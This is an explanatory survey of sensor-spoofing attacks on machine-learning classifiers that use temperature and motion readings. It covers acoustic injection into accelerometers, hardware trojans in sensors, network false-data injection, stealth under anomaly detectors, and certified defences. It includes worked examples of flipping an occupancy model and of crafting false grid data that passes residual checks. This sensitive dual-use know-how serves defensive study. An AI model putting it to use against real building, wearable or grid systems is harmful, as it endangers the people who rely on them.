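# Sensor-spoofing attacks on machine-learning decision systems: how falsified temperature and motion readings change model outputs

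## From a sensor reading to a decision, and who can falsify it

Sensor spoofing means making a sensor, or the channel that carries its data, report a value that does not match the physical world. For example, someone can blow warm air on a thermometer so that it reports 27 °C in a room at 21 °C, or leave the thermometer alone and rewrite its readings as they cross the building network. Spoofing differs from the sensor drift and breakdowns that engineers have long designed for because a person chooses the error.

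Many learned models now turn temperature and motion readings into decisions. Most are classifiers, which assign an input to one of several classes, such as "occupied" and "empty" for a room. Many classifiers perform human activity recognition, which means identifying what a person is doing from motion sensors that the person wears or carries. Anomaly detectors learn what normal readings look like and flag departures from them, for instance in the vibration of a pump. All of these models get their information about the room, the wearer or the pump only from sensor readings, so an attacker who can falsify the readings may be able to change the decision without altering the model.

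### Two readings, from source to action

A classifier can use readings from a thermometer on an office wall to help decide whether the room is occupied and needs heating. Another can use readings from an accelerometer in a wristband to help decide whether the wearer is walking, sitting or doing squats.

Both chains start with a physical quantity, the temperature of the air next to the wall unit in one and the acceleration of the wrist in the other. An attacker can change that quantity by heating, cooling or moving the sensor, which takes no knowledge of electronics. The sensor still works as its maker intended. If an attacker warms the air around the wall unit, for example, the sensor measures that air correctly, but it no longer follows that the room is warm.

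A transducer then turns the quantity into an electrical signal. *Trick or Heat?* (Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes three common kinds for temperature. A thermocouple joins two different metals and produces a small voltage that depends on a temperature difference. A resistance temperature device is a piece of metal whose resistance rises with temperature. A thermistor is made of metal oxides and responds much more strongly than the other two, but over a narrower range.

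The wristband holds a MEMS accelerometer, a chip-sized sensor that measures acceleration by the movement of tiny mechanical parts. *WALNUT*, a 2017 study of these chips by Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, describes how a small mass hangs on springs inside the sensor. Acceleration displaces the mass by a distance d, which changes a capacitance that the circuit converts into a voltage. The voltage represents the acceleration a = −kd/m, where k is the stiffness of the springs and m is the mass. The reading is the same whatever displaces the mass, and sound waves can displace it too. *WALNUT* therefore models the measured signal as ŝ(t) = s(t) + A·sₐ(t), where s is the true acceleration, sₐ is the acceleration that the sound imitates, and A is a factor for how much of the sound's effect gets through. An attacker can interfere at this point without touching the wristband, but must be close enough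 for the sound to reach it.

The transducer's signal is weak and noisy, so an amplifier enlarges it and a low-pass filter removes fluctuations faster than anything the sensor is supposed to measure. Wires and amplifiers also add weaknesses. A wire can pick up radio waves as an antenna does, for example, and Tu and colleagues used this to make an infant incubator act on a false temperature. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, distinguish a sensor's operating region, where output still follows input, from its saturation region, where the electronics have reached the limit of their power supply and the output goes flat. An attacker can steer the reading in the operating region, but once the sensor is saturated, no later processing can recover the true value.

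Next, an analogue-to-digital converter samples the voltage at regular intervals and rounds each sample to one of a fixed set of levels. Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen (2019), in *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks*, give the largest rounding error as

Q = (V_max − V_min) / 2^(N+1)

for a converter with N bits. If a thermometer covers 125 degrees, has a 10-bit converter and produces a voltage in proportion to temperature, Q comes to about 0.06 degrees. Rounding and noise together set a floor, and a false shift below that floor looks the same as ordinary measurement error. Sampling has another weakness. A fast signal that slips past the filter can come out of the converter looking like a slow one, and slow signals are what the software expects.

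From here on the reading is a number, and it travels over a circuit board, a radio link or the internet. Changing it at this stage is called false data injection and requires access to the device or the network, but no knowledge of sensor physics. Cryptography can protect the reading at this stage but not at earlier ones, so a temperature falsified earlier can still carry a valid digital signature. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020) point out in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself or the analogue part of the connection.

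The software usually decides from a series of readings. *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition using Wearables* (Haresamudram, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional procedure for motion data in five steps: collect the readings, clean them, cut them into time windows, compute features from each window, and classify the features. A feature is a number computed from raw readings and given to the model. For the wristband, it could be the mean, variance or energy of the acceleration, or the correlation between two axes; for the office, it could be the mean temperature over ten minutes. Deep neural networks merge the last two steps by learning their own features, but they still work on windows. *Dynamic Influence-Weighted Distillation for Single-IMU Activity Recognition* (2026), for example, uses acceleration data from 22 people doing outdoor sports,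 cut into one-second windows of 50 samples. Each window gets one of 19 labels, 18 for exercises and one for everything else.

An attacker inside this software could rewrite the features or the answer, but that is ordinary computer intrusion and doesn't require falsifying the sensor's readings.

The classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The system then acts on the chosen class. *A Survey on Sensor-based Threats and Attacks to Smart Devices and Applications*, by Sikder, Petracca and colleagues, mentions a presence sensor that turns on a smart thermostat when somebody enters the room. The heating then changes the temperature, which changes the next reading and creates a feedback loop.

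### What counts as out-of-band

In-band injection exposes a sensor to a false stimulus of the kind it is built to measure, such as hot air on a thermometer. Out-of-band injection changes the sensor's output with a signal it is not meant to measure, such as sound or radio waves. The research literature is mostly about out-of-band injection. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen found earlier papers using "injection", "interference", "spoofing" and "non-linearity" for much the same thing, and proposed "out-of-band signal injection" as the common name. Their definition requires an adversary to manipulate an interface not intended for communication, so that the digitised value no longer matches the true physical property. Heating a temperature sensor with an open flame does not meet this definition, because the flame changes the actual temperature and the sensor reports the change correctly.

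*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", security researchers' term for a structured survey, classifies out-of-band weaknesses by the physics of the attacking signal. In an out-of-range attack, the signal is the kind the sensor is built to measure but is too strong or too high in frequency, such as ultrasound aimed at a microphone made for speech. In a cross-field attack, it is a different kind of signal, such as sound aimed at an accelerometer. Cross-field attacks matter most for temperature and motion sensors, because an attacker who can apply the right kind of stimulus can usually just heat or shake the sensor.

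A rival term is "transduction attack", which means an attack that exploits the physics of a sensor to manipulate its output. Barua and Al Faruque use the term and attribute the problem to the transducer, which cannot distinguish legitimate inputs from fake ones. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen avoid it because an attack may enter through the wiring between the sensor and the rest of the system. Labels can also conflict between papers. Barua and Al Faruque call an attack in-band when the false and true signals share a frequency range, so they classify a well-known radio-wave attack on implanted cardiac devices as in-band. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen use the same attack as a leading example of out-of-band injection. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking what the attacker physically did.

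Both surveys also leave out the simplest attacks. Barua and Al Faruque exclude attackers who change a room's real pressure by switching its ventilation on and off, and Tu and colleagues exclude a malicious operator who alters the actual temperature around the sensor. These exclusions are sensible for a study of hardware flaws but wrong for studying whether a learned model can be misled, because the model receives the same false number whether the attacker exploits the sensor's hardware or changes the conditions around it.

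### Who the attackers are

The table sorts attackers by what they can reach. "Disrupt" means making the reading useless, "shift" means pushing it in a chosen direction, and "set" means producing a value the attacker chooses.

| Threat model | Access needed | Control gained | Sensors reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-band injection | Reach of the sensor, or control of something that heats, cools or moves it | Shift; set roughly, if the attacker can watch the reading | Any exposed sensor, usually one or a few at a time |
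| Out-of-band injection | Close enough for sound, light or radio waves to arrive; usually a similar device to study beforehand | Disrupt; on susceptible models also shift or set | Only models with a matching weakness, including some MEMS motion sensors and some analogue temperature sensors |
| Compromised device or network link | Malware, stolen credentials, or a place on the network from which to overwrite messages | Set | Every sensor whose data pass that point, possibly from far away |
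| Sensor altered before sale | A role in design, manufacture, assembly or repair, and in many cases a trigger signal near the sensor later on | Disrupt, or set a fixed or a changing value, depending on the alteration | Every altered unit, of almost any type |
| User who falsifies their own sensor | Full possession, with unlimited time and a display to check against | Shift; set by trial and error | The user's own devices |

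Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen formally define the grades of control. An existential injection moves the reading away from the truth by more than rounding and noise can explain. A selective injection produces one particular target waveform in the output, and a universal injection can do this for any waveform. Only the weakest grade, existential injection, matches the popular idea of jamming. The stronger grades matter for a classifier because a jammed sensor tends to produce readings that no real room or wrist would, and a simple plausibility check can catch those.

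Researchers usually assume that an out-of-band attacker has no contact with the target, but they still grant the attacker considerable capabilities. Trippel and colleagues assume the attacker can buy an identical device, take it apart and study how it responds, and can either bring a loudspeaker or trick the victim's own phone into playing the sound. Tu and colleagues assume the attacker can watch the temperature display or the heating light while adjusting the signal. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience in systems that join computers to physical processes, notes that such attacks require no digital break-in and often look like a quirk of the environment.

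An attacker on the network link has the most freedom to choose the values the system receives. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who reads and overwrites messages inside a vehicle, which is possible where the messages carry no authentication. The attacker controls only some of the sensors. For those, the system receives ỹ = y + a, where y is the true reading and a is the amount the attacker adds. The other readings arrive unchanged. The same notation would fit a building's temperature network.

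Until recently there was little work on altering analogue sensor circuits before the sensor reaches the buyer. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added small analogue components to 14 sensors, including temperature, infrared motion and inclination sensors. An external physical signal, such as light or sound, activates the hidden function, which can lock the output at a preset value, make it follow the attacker's signal, or permanently shut the sensor down. In 50 attempts per design, the trigger worked between 82 and 100 per cent of the time. Before activation, the altered sensors' readings stayed within about 3 per cent of those from unaltered sensors. In most of the prototypes, the added components were on a separate circuit board next to a purchased sensor. The experiments establish that the circuits work and are hard to notice in routine testing, but it is still an assumption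 that somebody could get them through a real factory.

Security researchers have given the least attention to the last row of the table, because they mostly assume a victim who would object to false readings. A person whose insurer or employer rewards activity has a reason to falsify the readings and wears the sensor. Trippel and colleagues used sound to make a Fitbit count steps that nobody took, but the wearer could get the same result by swinging an arm. Passwords, enclosures and encrypted links don't prevent this.

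### What the attacker knows and wants

Attackers differ in knowledge as well as access. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its learned weights, and can calculate which change in the input would change the scores most. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Xiao and colleagues apply these terms to the sensor instead. In their survey, a white-box attack is one that requires details such as which model of sensor is used and which signals it is sensitive to. The two kinds of knowledge are independent, so an attacker may know exactly how to raise a thermistor's reading by four degrees without knowing how that would affect the occupancy model's output.

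An attacker may also know what the untouched sensors report, which is often more useful in practice. Suppose the office also has a humidity sensor and a second thermometer in the corridor. A false reading of 27 °C is convincing only if it is consistent with theirs. An attacker who can see those readings can choose a false value that fits them, as the network attacker in the vehicle study does. Someone outside the building with a radio transmitter would usually have to guess what the other sensors report.

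Attackers also differ in their goals. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong output, while an untargeted attack aims for any wrong output. The sports data has 19 labels, so an untargeted attack on one window can succeed with any of 18 wrong labels, while a targeted attack can succeed with only one. The usual measure, attack success rate, is the share of attempts in which the model gives an output the attacker wanted. It tends to be much higher for untargeted attacks, so comparing it between papers can be misleading.

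An evasion attack alters a model's inputs after training, while a poisoning attack alters the data the model learns from. An input deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example. Sikder and colleagues give smart thermostats that adjust to a household's habits as an example of self-learning devices. These thermostats keep collecting training data after installation, so a spoofed sensor could in principle both cause a wrong decision now and teach the model a wrong pattern that affects later decisions.

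Finally, the attacker may need to stay unnoticed, though this may not matter to a prankster. If an anomaly detector monitors the readings, the attacker has to balance the size of the error against the risk of detection. In the vehicle study, this is an optimisation problem in which the attacker makes the error in the system's estimate as large as possible while keeping the detector's alarm score below its threshold. A tighter threshold reduces the largest error that can pass but causes more false alarms when there is no attack. User interaction also affects stealth, because a victim who has to open a file may become suspicious. Sikder and colleagues include it among their metrics for rating attacks, along with the device access and privileges an attack requires.

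### Why a false reading need not become a false decision

Averaging and the model's decision margin can keep a falsified reading from changing the action. Suppose an office thermometer reports every ten seconds, so a ten-minute window holds 60 readings, all 21 °C. If an attacker changes one reading to 27 °C, the mean rises by 6/60, or 0.1 °C. Suppose also that the margin between "empty" and "occupied" is 1.0 and narrows by 0.2 for each degree the mean rises. The false reading then narrows the margin by only 0.02, and the decision stays the same. If the attacker holds the reading at 27 °C for the full ten minutes, the mean rises by 6 °C and the margin narrows by 1.2, which is enough to flip the decision.

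The choice of features matters as much as the size of the error. The single spike that barely changes the mean raises the window's maximum by the full 6 degrees, which would affect a model that gives weight to the maximum. On the wristband, a constant false offset shifts the mean acceleration but leaves the variance unchanged, while a rapid false oscillation around zero changes the variance and has little effect on the mean. An attacker who can only produce oscillations may therefore be able to change the output of one model but not of another that uses the same sensor, because errors in a feature don't affect a model that ignores it.

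Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate or decision, provides a further check. Xiao and colleagues consider it hard to attack many sensors at once, since even two motion sensors of different makes usually respond to different sound frequencies. But they also report that researchers have corrupted the combined result in systems that calculate orientation from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. Spoofing one sensor was enough because that sensor dominated the result. Similarly, a second thermometer gives little protection if it counts for only a tenth of the estimate. Interference that travels along a shared power cable can also reach every redundant sensor at the same time.

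Feedback can also either limit or worsen the effects of a false reading. Xiao and colleagues note that flight controllers ignore most fast oscillations in a spoofed gyroscope, much as they ignore vibration, and that a system with a record of its recent actions can roughly predict its next sensor readings. But when a controller corrects an error that exists only in the sensor reading, it creates a real one. For example, a falsely low temperature reading keeps a heater running. Gyroscope errors also accumulate, because the system calculates its heading by adding up rotation over time.

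In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 papers on attacks on the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, and concluded that a successful attack on a component does not guarantee harm to the system. They grade each error by its precision (how exactly the attacker controls it), its continuity (whether it lasts over successive measurements) and its intensity (whether it exceeds ordinary faults), then examine the conditions under which it passes each module. Later modules can stop a strong attack, but they can also make a weak one succeed. In one of the survey's examples, an attacker creates a phantom vehicle by firing laser pulses at a lidar, the sensor that measures distance by laser. Making the car brake hard with a phantom directly in front of it is difficult, because current equipment cannot easily place one that close. A phantom further away is feasible, and if it persists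 and appears to move, the car's prediction software may project its path into a collision and make the car brake anyway.

The reasoning from the lidar case also applies to thermometers and wristbands, but the numbers don't. An attack changes a decision only if the attacker can physically produce an error that crosses the particular model's decision margin. A robustness certificate proves that no manipulation within stated limits can change a given decision, but somebody still has to show that real attackers stay within those limits. Experiments that measure only the sensor's output don't test how the model responds. If researchers instead edit recorded readings, they still need to show that someone could produce those readings with heat, sound or a hand on the device.

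## Theory: how far false readings can move a classifier

The smallest change to a falsified reading that moves a model's score across the boundary between two classes depends on the model and the other readings. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, this change can be calculated exactly.

### A model with two sensors

Suppose a model decides whether an office is occupied from the air temperature T, in °C, and from M, the share of the last ten minutes in which a motion sensor registered movement. The model computes the score

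z = −4 + 0.5(T − 18) + 3M

and outputs "occupied" when z is above 0 and "empty" otherwise. The probability it assigns to "occupied" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which equals one half at z = 0. The weights are invented for this example, but logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, has this form.

On a cool morning with nobody in the room, T = 19 and M = 0. The score is −3.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.03. An attacker who wants the output "occupied" has to add more than 3.5 to the score. Each false degree adds 0.5, so an attacker who controls only the thermometer has to push the reading past 26 °C, seven degrees above the true temperature. An attacker who controls only the motion sensor can raise M to 1 at most, which brings the score to −0.5 and the probability to about 0.38, so the output stays "empty". An attacker who controls both sensors can change the output with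 constant false motion and a reading just over 20 °C.

Suppose the building's software rejects any temperature above 24 °C. The temperature-only attack can then move the score only as far as −1. The check does not stop the attack on both sensors, because that attack uses a reading of 20.1 °C, an ordinary office temperature. If the software responds to a rejected reading by assuming, as a precaution, that the room is occupied, an attacker can get the desired output just by triggering the check.

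In general, the decision flips only if the combined reach of the controlled sensors exceeds the distance to the boundary. A sensor's reach is the largest change in the score that the attacker can cause through it, given what they can physically produce and what the checks let through. In a linear model, the reach of sensor i is the largest attainable value of wᵢ(xᵢ′ − xᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight, xᵢ the true reading and xᵢ′ the false one, with signs chosen so that a positive value moves the score towards the boundary. The reaches of several sensors add up. With the range check in place, the thermometer's reach is 2.5 and the motion sensor's is 3. Neither exceeds the distance of 3.5 to the boundary, but their sum of 5.5 does.

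The distance to the boundary also changes from moment to moment. When somebody is working in the same office, with T = 22 and M = 0.8, the score is only 0.4. An attacker can make the model output "empty" by lowering the temperature reading by slightly more than 0.8 °C, or by partly covering the motion sensor so that M falls below two-thirds. In this example, hiding a person is much easier than making an empty office look occupied, and no single number of degrees measures the model's robustness.

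Small errors can add up when a model has many inputs. A one-second window from a three-axis accelerometer with 50 samples per axis contains 150 numbers. Suppose a linear model gives each number a weight of +0.2 or −0.2. An error of 0.1 in one number moves the score by 0.02, but an error of 0.1 in all of them, each with the right sign, moves it by 3. The attacker has to know the weights to choose the signs, and has to control the waveform sample by sample to apply them. A constant false offset would move the score much less, because the positive and negative weights would largely cancel.

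### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, and each result leads to another test or to an output. Suppose a tree for the same office outputs "occupied" if M is above 0.05. Otherwise, it outputs "occupied" if T is above 23.5 °C and "empty" if not. In the empty room at 19 °C, a little over 30 seconds of false motion would change the tree's output to "occupied", whereas ten minutes of it could not change the linear model's output. The attacker could also succeed by falsifying only the temperature, because a reading of 23.6 °C would produce "occupied" and still pass the range check at 24 °C.

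How far false readings can move a decision tree's output therefore depends little on slopes. Changing T from 10 to 23 °C has no effect, but raising it one more degree can change the answer. A tester who changes every reading by a tenth of a degree will usually find no effect and may wrongly conclude that the tree is robust.

For a single tree, a complete check is still easy because software can go through the end points one by one. Each end point corresponds to a range of allowed values for every input. The attacker can reach it if the true values of the uncontrolled inputs already lie in their ranges and the attacker can move each controlled input into its range. Many practical systems, however, add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. One false reading may cross thresholds in many of them at once, so the software has to examine combinations of end points.

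### Deep networks and the Lipschitz bound

In a deep network, one extra degree can have a different effect for every combination of the other inputs. Researchers therefore look for a limit on how fast the output can change anywhere. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, give the standard definition: a function f is C-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

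‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C‖x − y‖.

The bars stand for length, here the square root of the sum of squares. The smallest C for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant. If f produces a list of class scores, the gap between two scores can change by at most √2·C times the length of the falsification. So if δ is the list of errors that the attacker adds to the inputs, the decision cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < margin / (√2·C).

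The occupancy model has one score instead of two, so the factor √2 drops out. Its Lipschitz constant is √(0.5² + 3²), or about 3.04, and the formula guarantees that the decision in the empty room won't change under any falsification with a length below 3.5/3.04, or about 1.15. For the thermometer alone, that means 1.15 degrees, although an attacker would need to shift the reading by seven. The constant is correct, but the guarantee is too low because the formula treats every error as if it were in the most sensitive direction, which here is mostly motion. The formula also counts one degree as equal to the difference between no motion and constant motion. Setting separate limits for each sensor fixes both problems and, for a linear model, gives the exact answer.

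Nobody has an efficient general method for computing the constant of a deep network, a problem that Khromov and Singh describe as NP-hard. The usual way round this is to take the network apart. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and then applies a simple function, the activation, which in common designs never enlarges a difference. A layer can therefore stretch a difference by no more than the largest singular value of its matrix, σ(W), and a network with L layers satisfies

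C ≤ σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W_L).

The product is usually far too large because the layers rarely all stretch the same quantity. Suppose one layer doubles quantity A and halves quantity B, and the next halves A and doubles B. Together they leave both unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. After ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the product is more than a million. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives another reason: the product would be valid even for activations with negative slopes, so it doesn't make use of the narrower range of slopes, between 0 and 1, that common activations have.

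In 2023, Khromov and Singh compared this upper bound with a lower bound, the steepest slope they found at actual data points. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The true maximum seems to be closer to the lower bound. In a toy problem with two inputs, they sampled a million points across the entire input space and found a steepest slope of about 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 and an upper bound of 389. But a lower bound can't guarantee a limit, since the slope may be steeper at points nobody checked. Vision transformers, image models whose attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, have no such upper bound. By 2025 researchers had developed tighter methods, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds* still described the product as arguably the most popular choice for large networks, because it is easy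 to compute.

Classifiers for temperature and motion data usually have far fewer layers than ResNet50, so the gap should be much smaller, but it could still matter. If the bound is three times too large, a network that withstands errors of up to three degrees would be certified for only one.

A robustness certificate, such as the one the Lipschitz formula provides, guarantees that errors up to a given size cannot change the classifier's output, even under attacks not yet invented. A successful attack proves that an error of the size it used is enough to change the output. In the empty office, the Lipschitz formula covers errors up to 1.15 degrees, and an attacker succeeds by reporting 27 °C, an error of eight degrees. The smallest error that works therefore lies between those two values, and a better certificate or a better attack would narrow the range. A failed attack proves very little,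 since a better one might have worked.

### When the attacker controls a few sensors completely

Certificates for small errors don't help against an attacker on the network link who can set a thermometer's reading to any value. For such an attacker, it makes more sense to limit the number of falsified sensors than the size of the errors. Researchers call these attacks sparse, or ℓ₀, attacks, after the notation for counting the entries that differ.

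Suppose nine small models each read a different sensor and vote on whether the office is occupied. Seven vote "empty" and two vote "occupied", so "empty" leads by five. An attacker who falsifies one sensor can switch at most one vote from "empty" to "occupied", which reduces the lead by two. After two false sensors "empty" still leads by one, and after three "occupied" wins by five votes to four. In general, a lead of more than 2k votes survives any k false sensors, regardless of the size of the errors or the type of model behind each vote.

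Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence on this argument. They divide the features among several submodels so that no two submodels share a feature, and the class with the most votes wins. The decision provably survives changes to r features, where r is half the lead, rounded down. (They first subtract one from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie.)

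The certificate covers poisoning as well as evasion. An attacker who controls one sensor in a network can falsify its readings in every training example. Most certified defences against poisoning assume that the attacker alters only a small share of the examples, often less than 1 per cent, so they give no guarantee against this attack. If the features are divided among submodels, a sensor falsified throughout training corrupts only the one submodel that uses it.

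One test used models that predict temperature from the 128 features of a weather dataset, such as date, longitude and latitude. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 3 °C of the true value. With settings that favoured robustness, the median prediction could withstand arbitrary changes to four features, and 76.1 per cent of predictions were correct. With settings that let the median prediction withstand changes to only one feature, 85.3 per cent were correct. Increasing robustness reduces accuracy because a submodel cannot use the relationship between two features if it receives only one of them.

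The theorem is stated in terms of features, but a physical attacker takes over sensors. The mean, variance and energy of a wristband's acceleration are separate features, but they all come from one chip, and a false oscillation can change several of them together. If different submodels use them, one false sensor can change several votes. For the same guarantee to hold for sensors, all the features from one sensor must go to the same submodel. If each sensor instead feeds up to m submodels, the winning class's lead must exceed 2km votes, where k is the number of falsified sensors. There must also be enough sensors, because with only two submodels the lead is at most two votes, and one false sensor can reduce that to a tie. A single fan heater, or a single compromised gateway through which all nine sensors report, can make k equal to nine.

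Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, used random samples instead of fixed voters. Their classifier keeps h randomly chosen inputs out of d, deletes the rest and classifies what remains. It does this many times and outputs the most frequent answer. If k inputs are false, the chance that a sample contains at least one of them is

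Δ = 1 − C(d−k, h) / C(d, h),

where C(d, h) is the number of ways to choose h items from d. Samples without a false input give the same answer as before the attack, so the attacker can change the share of any class by at most Δ. If the winning class has a share above 0.5 + Δ, it must still win. With 20 sensors, samples of three and two false sensors, Δ is about 0.28, so the winner needs just over 78 per cent of the samples. The guarantee carries a small chance of error, because the classifier estimates the shares from a finite number of samples.

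Levine and Feizi tested their method on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They certified more than half of the images against any change to eight pixels. When they attacked the same classifier with the best methods available in 2019, they typically had to change about 31 pixels to succeed. For a typical image, the smallest change that works is therefore between nine and roughly 31 pixels. On the weather data, the median certificate covered four features with the 2023 voting method and one with a refined version of random deletion. Voting was also about 3,000 times faster, because random deletion evaluates up to 100,000 samples for each decision.

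In 2024, Wang, Fu and colleagues published *MMCert*, which they describe as the first certificate for models that combine different kinds of data (multimodal models). It has a separate limit on false readings for each kind of data. Suppose an attacker can falsify one temperature reading and 20 motion readings. A certificate with a single limit would have to cover any 21 false readings, including 21 false temperatures, which is stricter than necessary. *MMCert* takes random samples from each kind of data separately and calculates how likely they are to contain no false elements. In tests on camera and depth images of roads, and on video with sound, it clearly outperformed a certificate that treats all the data alike.

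*MMCert* counts elements of a recording, such as pixels or audio frames. For an office thermometer, the equivalent would be individual readings. If an attacker falsifies all 60 readings in a ten-minute window, every sample of temperature readings contains false ones, and the certificate no longer guarantees anything. This approach can cover brief glitches in several sensors, but not an attacker who takes over one sensor for the whole window.

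A model may also depend much more on one kind of data than on another. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) links this preference to the weakness of multimodal models against attacks on one particular kind of data. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports large differences in how much the models could withstand when one kind of data was altered at a time. Attacks that concentrated on the more vulnerable kind were stronger than attacks that spread the same effort evenly. Similarly, in the occupancy example, 20 percentage points of false motion affect the output more than a full degree of false temperature.

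### Recovering the true value despite false sensors

Engineers can try to estimate the true temperature or position first and give the classifier only that estimate, instead of making the classifier itself robust. The mathematics of how many false sensors such an estimate can tolerate predates research on adversarial examples.

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading as an interval that should contain the true value. A thermometer that reads 21.0 °C and is accurate to half a degree gives the interval from 20.5 to 21.5 °C. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. Marzullo's method returns the range from the lowest to the highest point that lies in at least n − f intervals.

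Suppose four sound thermometers, each accurate to half a degree, read 20.8, 21.0, 21.1 and 21.3 °C, and an attacker makes a fifth read 27 °C. With f = 1, the result runs from 20.8 to 21.3 °C, and the false reading has no influence. A false reading closer to the others has more effect. If the fifth thermometer reads 21.9 °C, its interval overlaps those of three sound thermometers, and the upper end of the result rises to 21.5 °C. The midpoint rises by 0.1 degrees, which would move the occupancy model's score by 0.05.

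Marzullo proved that if f sensors are wrong and f is less than half the total, the result is no wider than the interval in position 2f + 1 when all the intervals are sorted from narrowest to widest. Once f reaches half, false sensors can make the result arbitrarily wide. A false sensor may also misstate its own accuracy, for example by reporting an interval 50 degrees wide. In that case, fewer than a third of the sensors can be wrong if the result is to be no wider than at least one sound sensor's interval, so tolerating one bad thermometer takes four in total.

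The proof requires knowing f in advance, and Marzullo assumes that sensors fail independently. That assumption is reasonable for worn-out parts but not for attacks, since warm air from one hairdryer can reach three thermometers on the same wall. Each working sensor's interval must also contain the true value. But a room has no single temperature, so a thermometer by the window and one by the door can both work correctly and still disagree by two degrees. If an engineer widens the intervals to allow for this, the attacker also gets more room to shift the result.

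Intervals compare readings taken at the same moment. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, also use knowledge of how a system changes over time. In their model,

x(t+1) = A·x(t)  and  y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the state of the system, such as the temperatures of several rooms, and the matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next. The readings y depend on the state through the matrix C, and e contains the attacker's false additions. These additions can be any size but affect only the sensors the attacker controls.

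Fawzi and colleagues proved that a system's state can be recovered despite any s false sensors exactly when every two different states would produce different readings on more than 2s sensors over the observation period. For example, suppose that one sensor may be false and that states X and Y differ in their readings on only two sensors. By falsifying one of those two, an attacker can make the data fit both states. No calculation can then tell them apart, because either X is true and the first sensor is false, or Y is true and the second sensor is false. Equivalently, the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2s of them are removed. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) calls this property sparse observability and points out that recovery is impossible once half or more of the sensors are false. Fawzi and colleagues showed that almost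 all systems can tolerate any number of false sensors below this limit, in the mathematical sense that the exceptions have zero volume among all possible matrices.

Suppose two rooms are perfectly insulated from each other and each has two thermometers. The first room's temperature affects only its own two sensors, so if they disagree, nobody can tell which is false, even with the readings from the second room. If heat passes through the wall, the first room's temperature gradually affects the second room's, and vice versa. All four sensors then carry information about both rooms, and the system can tolerate one false sensor.

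In theory, this works even if almost no heat passes through the wall, because the theorem assumes no noise. Suppose that a thousandth of the temperature difference crosses the wall in each time step. A false reading that is off by five degrees in the first room would then imply a difference of only 0.005 degrees in the second room after one step, while a 10-bit thermometer can have a rounding error of about 0.06 degrees. The discrepancy would take around a dozen steps to become that large, although the theorem requires only two. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that removing any 2s sensors is the right test for exact recovery only when there is no noise. In *Robust State Estimation against Sparse Integrity Attacks*, Han, Mo and Xie (2016) instead designed an estimator with a provable upper bound on the error an attack can cause. A bounded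 error is good enough for a classifier if the bound is smaller than the distance to the decision boundary.

The other assumptions are also hard to meet in buildings. Fawzi and colleagues require a linear system with a known matrix A, but the heat flow between two rooms changes whenever somebody opens a door. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends sparse observability to nonlinear systems, but the engineer still needs a correct model. Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, reasoning that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. This assumption is more realistic for a hacker than for someone with a hairdryer, who can walk from one sensor to another.

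Checking how many false sensors a given system can tolerate is hard. The straightforward method may have to test every subset of sensors, or about a million subsets for 20 sensors. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data is also NP-hard. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of their number. For several thermometers that each read the same temperature once, this means taking the median. The faster method requires a stricter condition: for every nonzero state, the total signal on any s sensors must be weaker than the total signal on all the others.

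### False data that pass the consistency check

Many systems only check whether readings fit together and don't try to correct false ones. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker who knows what the check expects can get past it. A grid's control centre estimates the state x from the meter readings z, using the linear model z = Hx + e, where H describes the layout of the grid and e is ordinary measurement error. It then uses the estimate x̂ to calculate what the meters should have read, Hx̂. If the difference ‖z − Hx̂‖, called the residual, exceeds a threshold, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad.

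An attacker adds a list of false amounts a to the readings and chooses a = Hc for some c. These are exactly the changes that the meters would show if the true state had moved by c. The estimate therefore also moves by c, and the new residual is

‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖.

The false readings leave the residual unchanged, so they pass the check if the original readings did. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, and the attacker can make c as large as they like.

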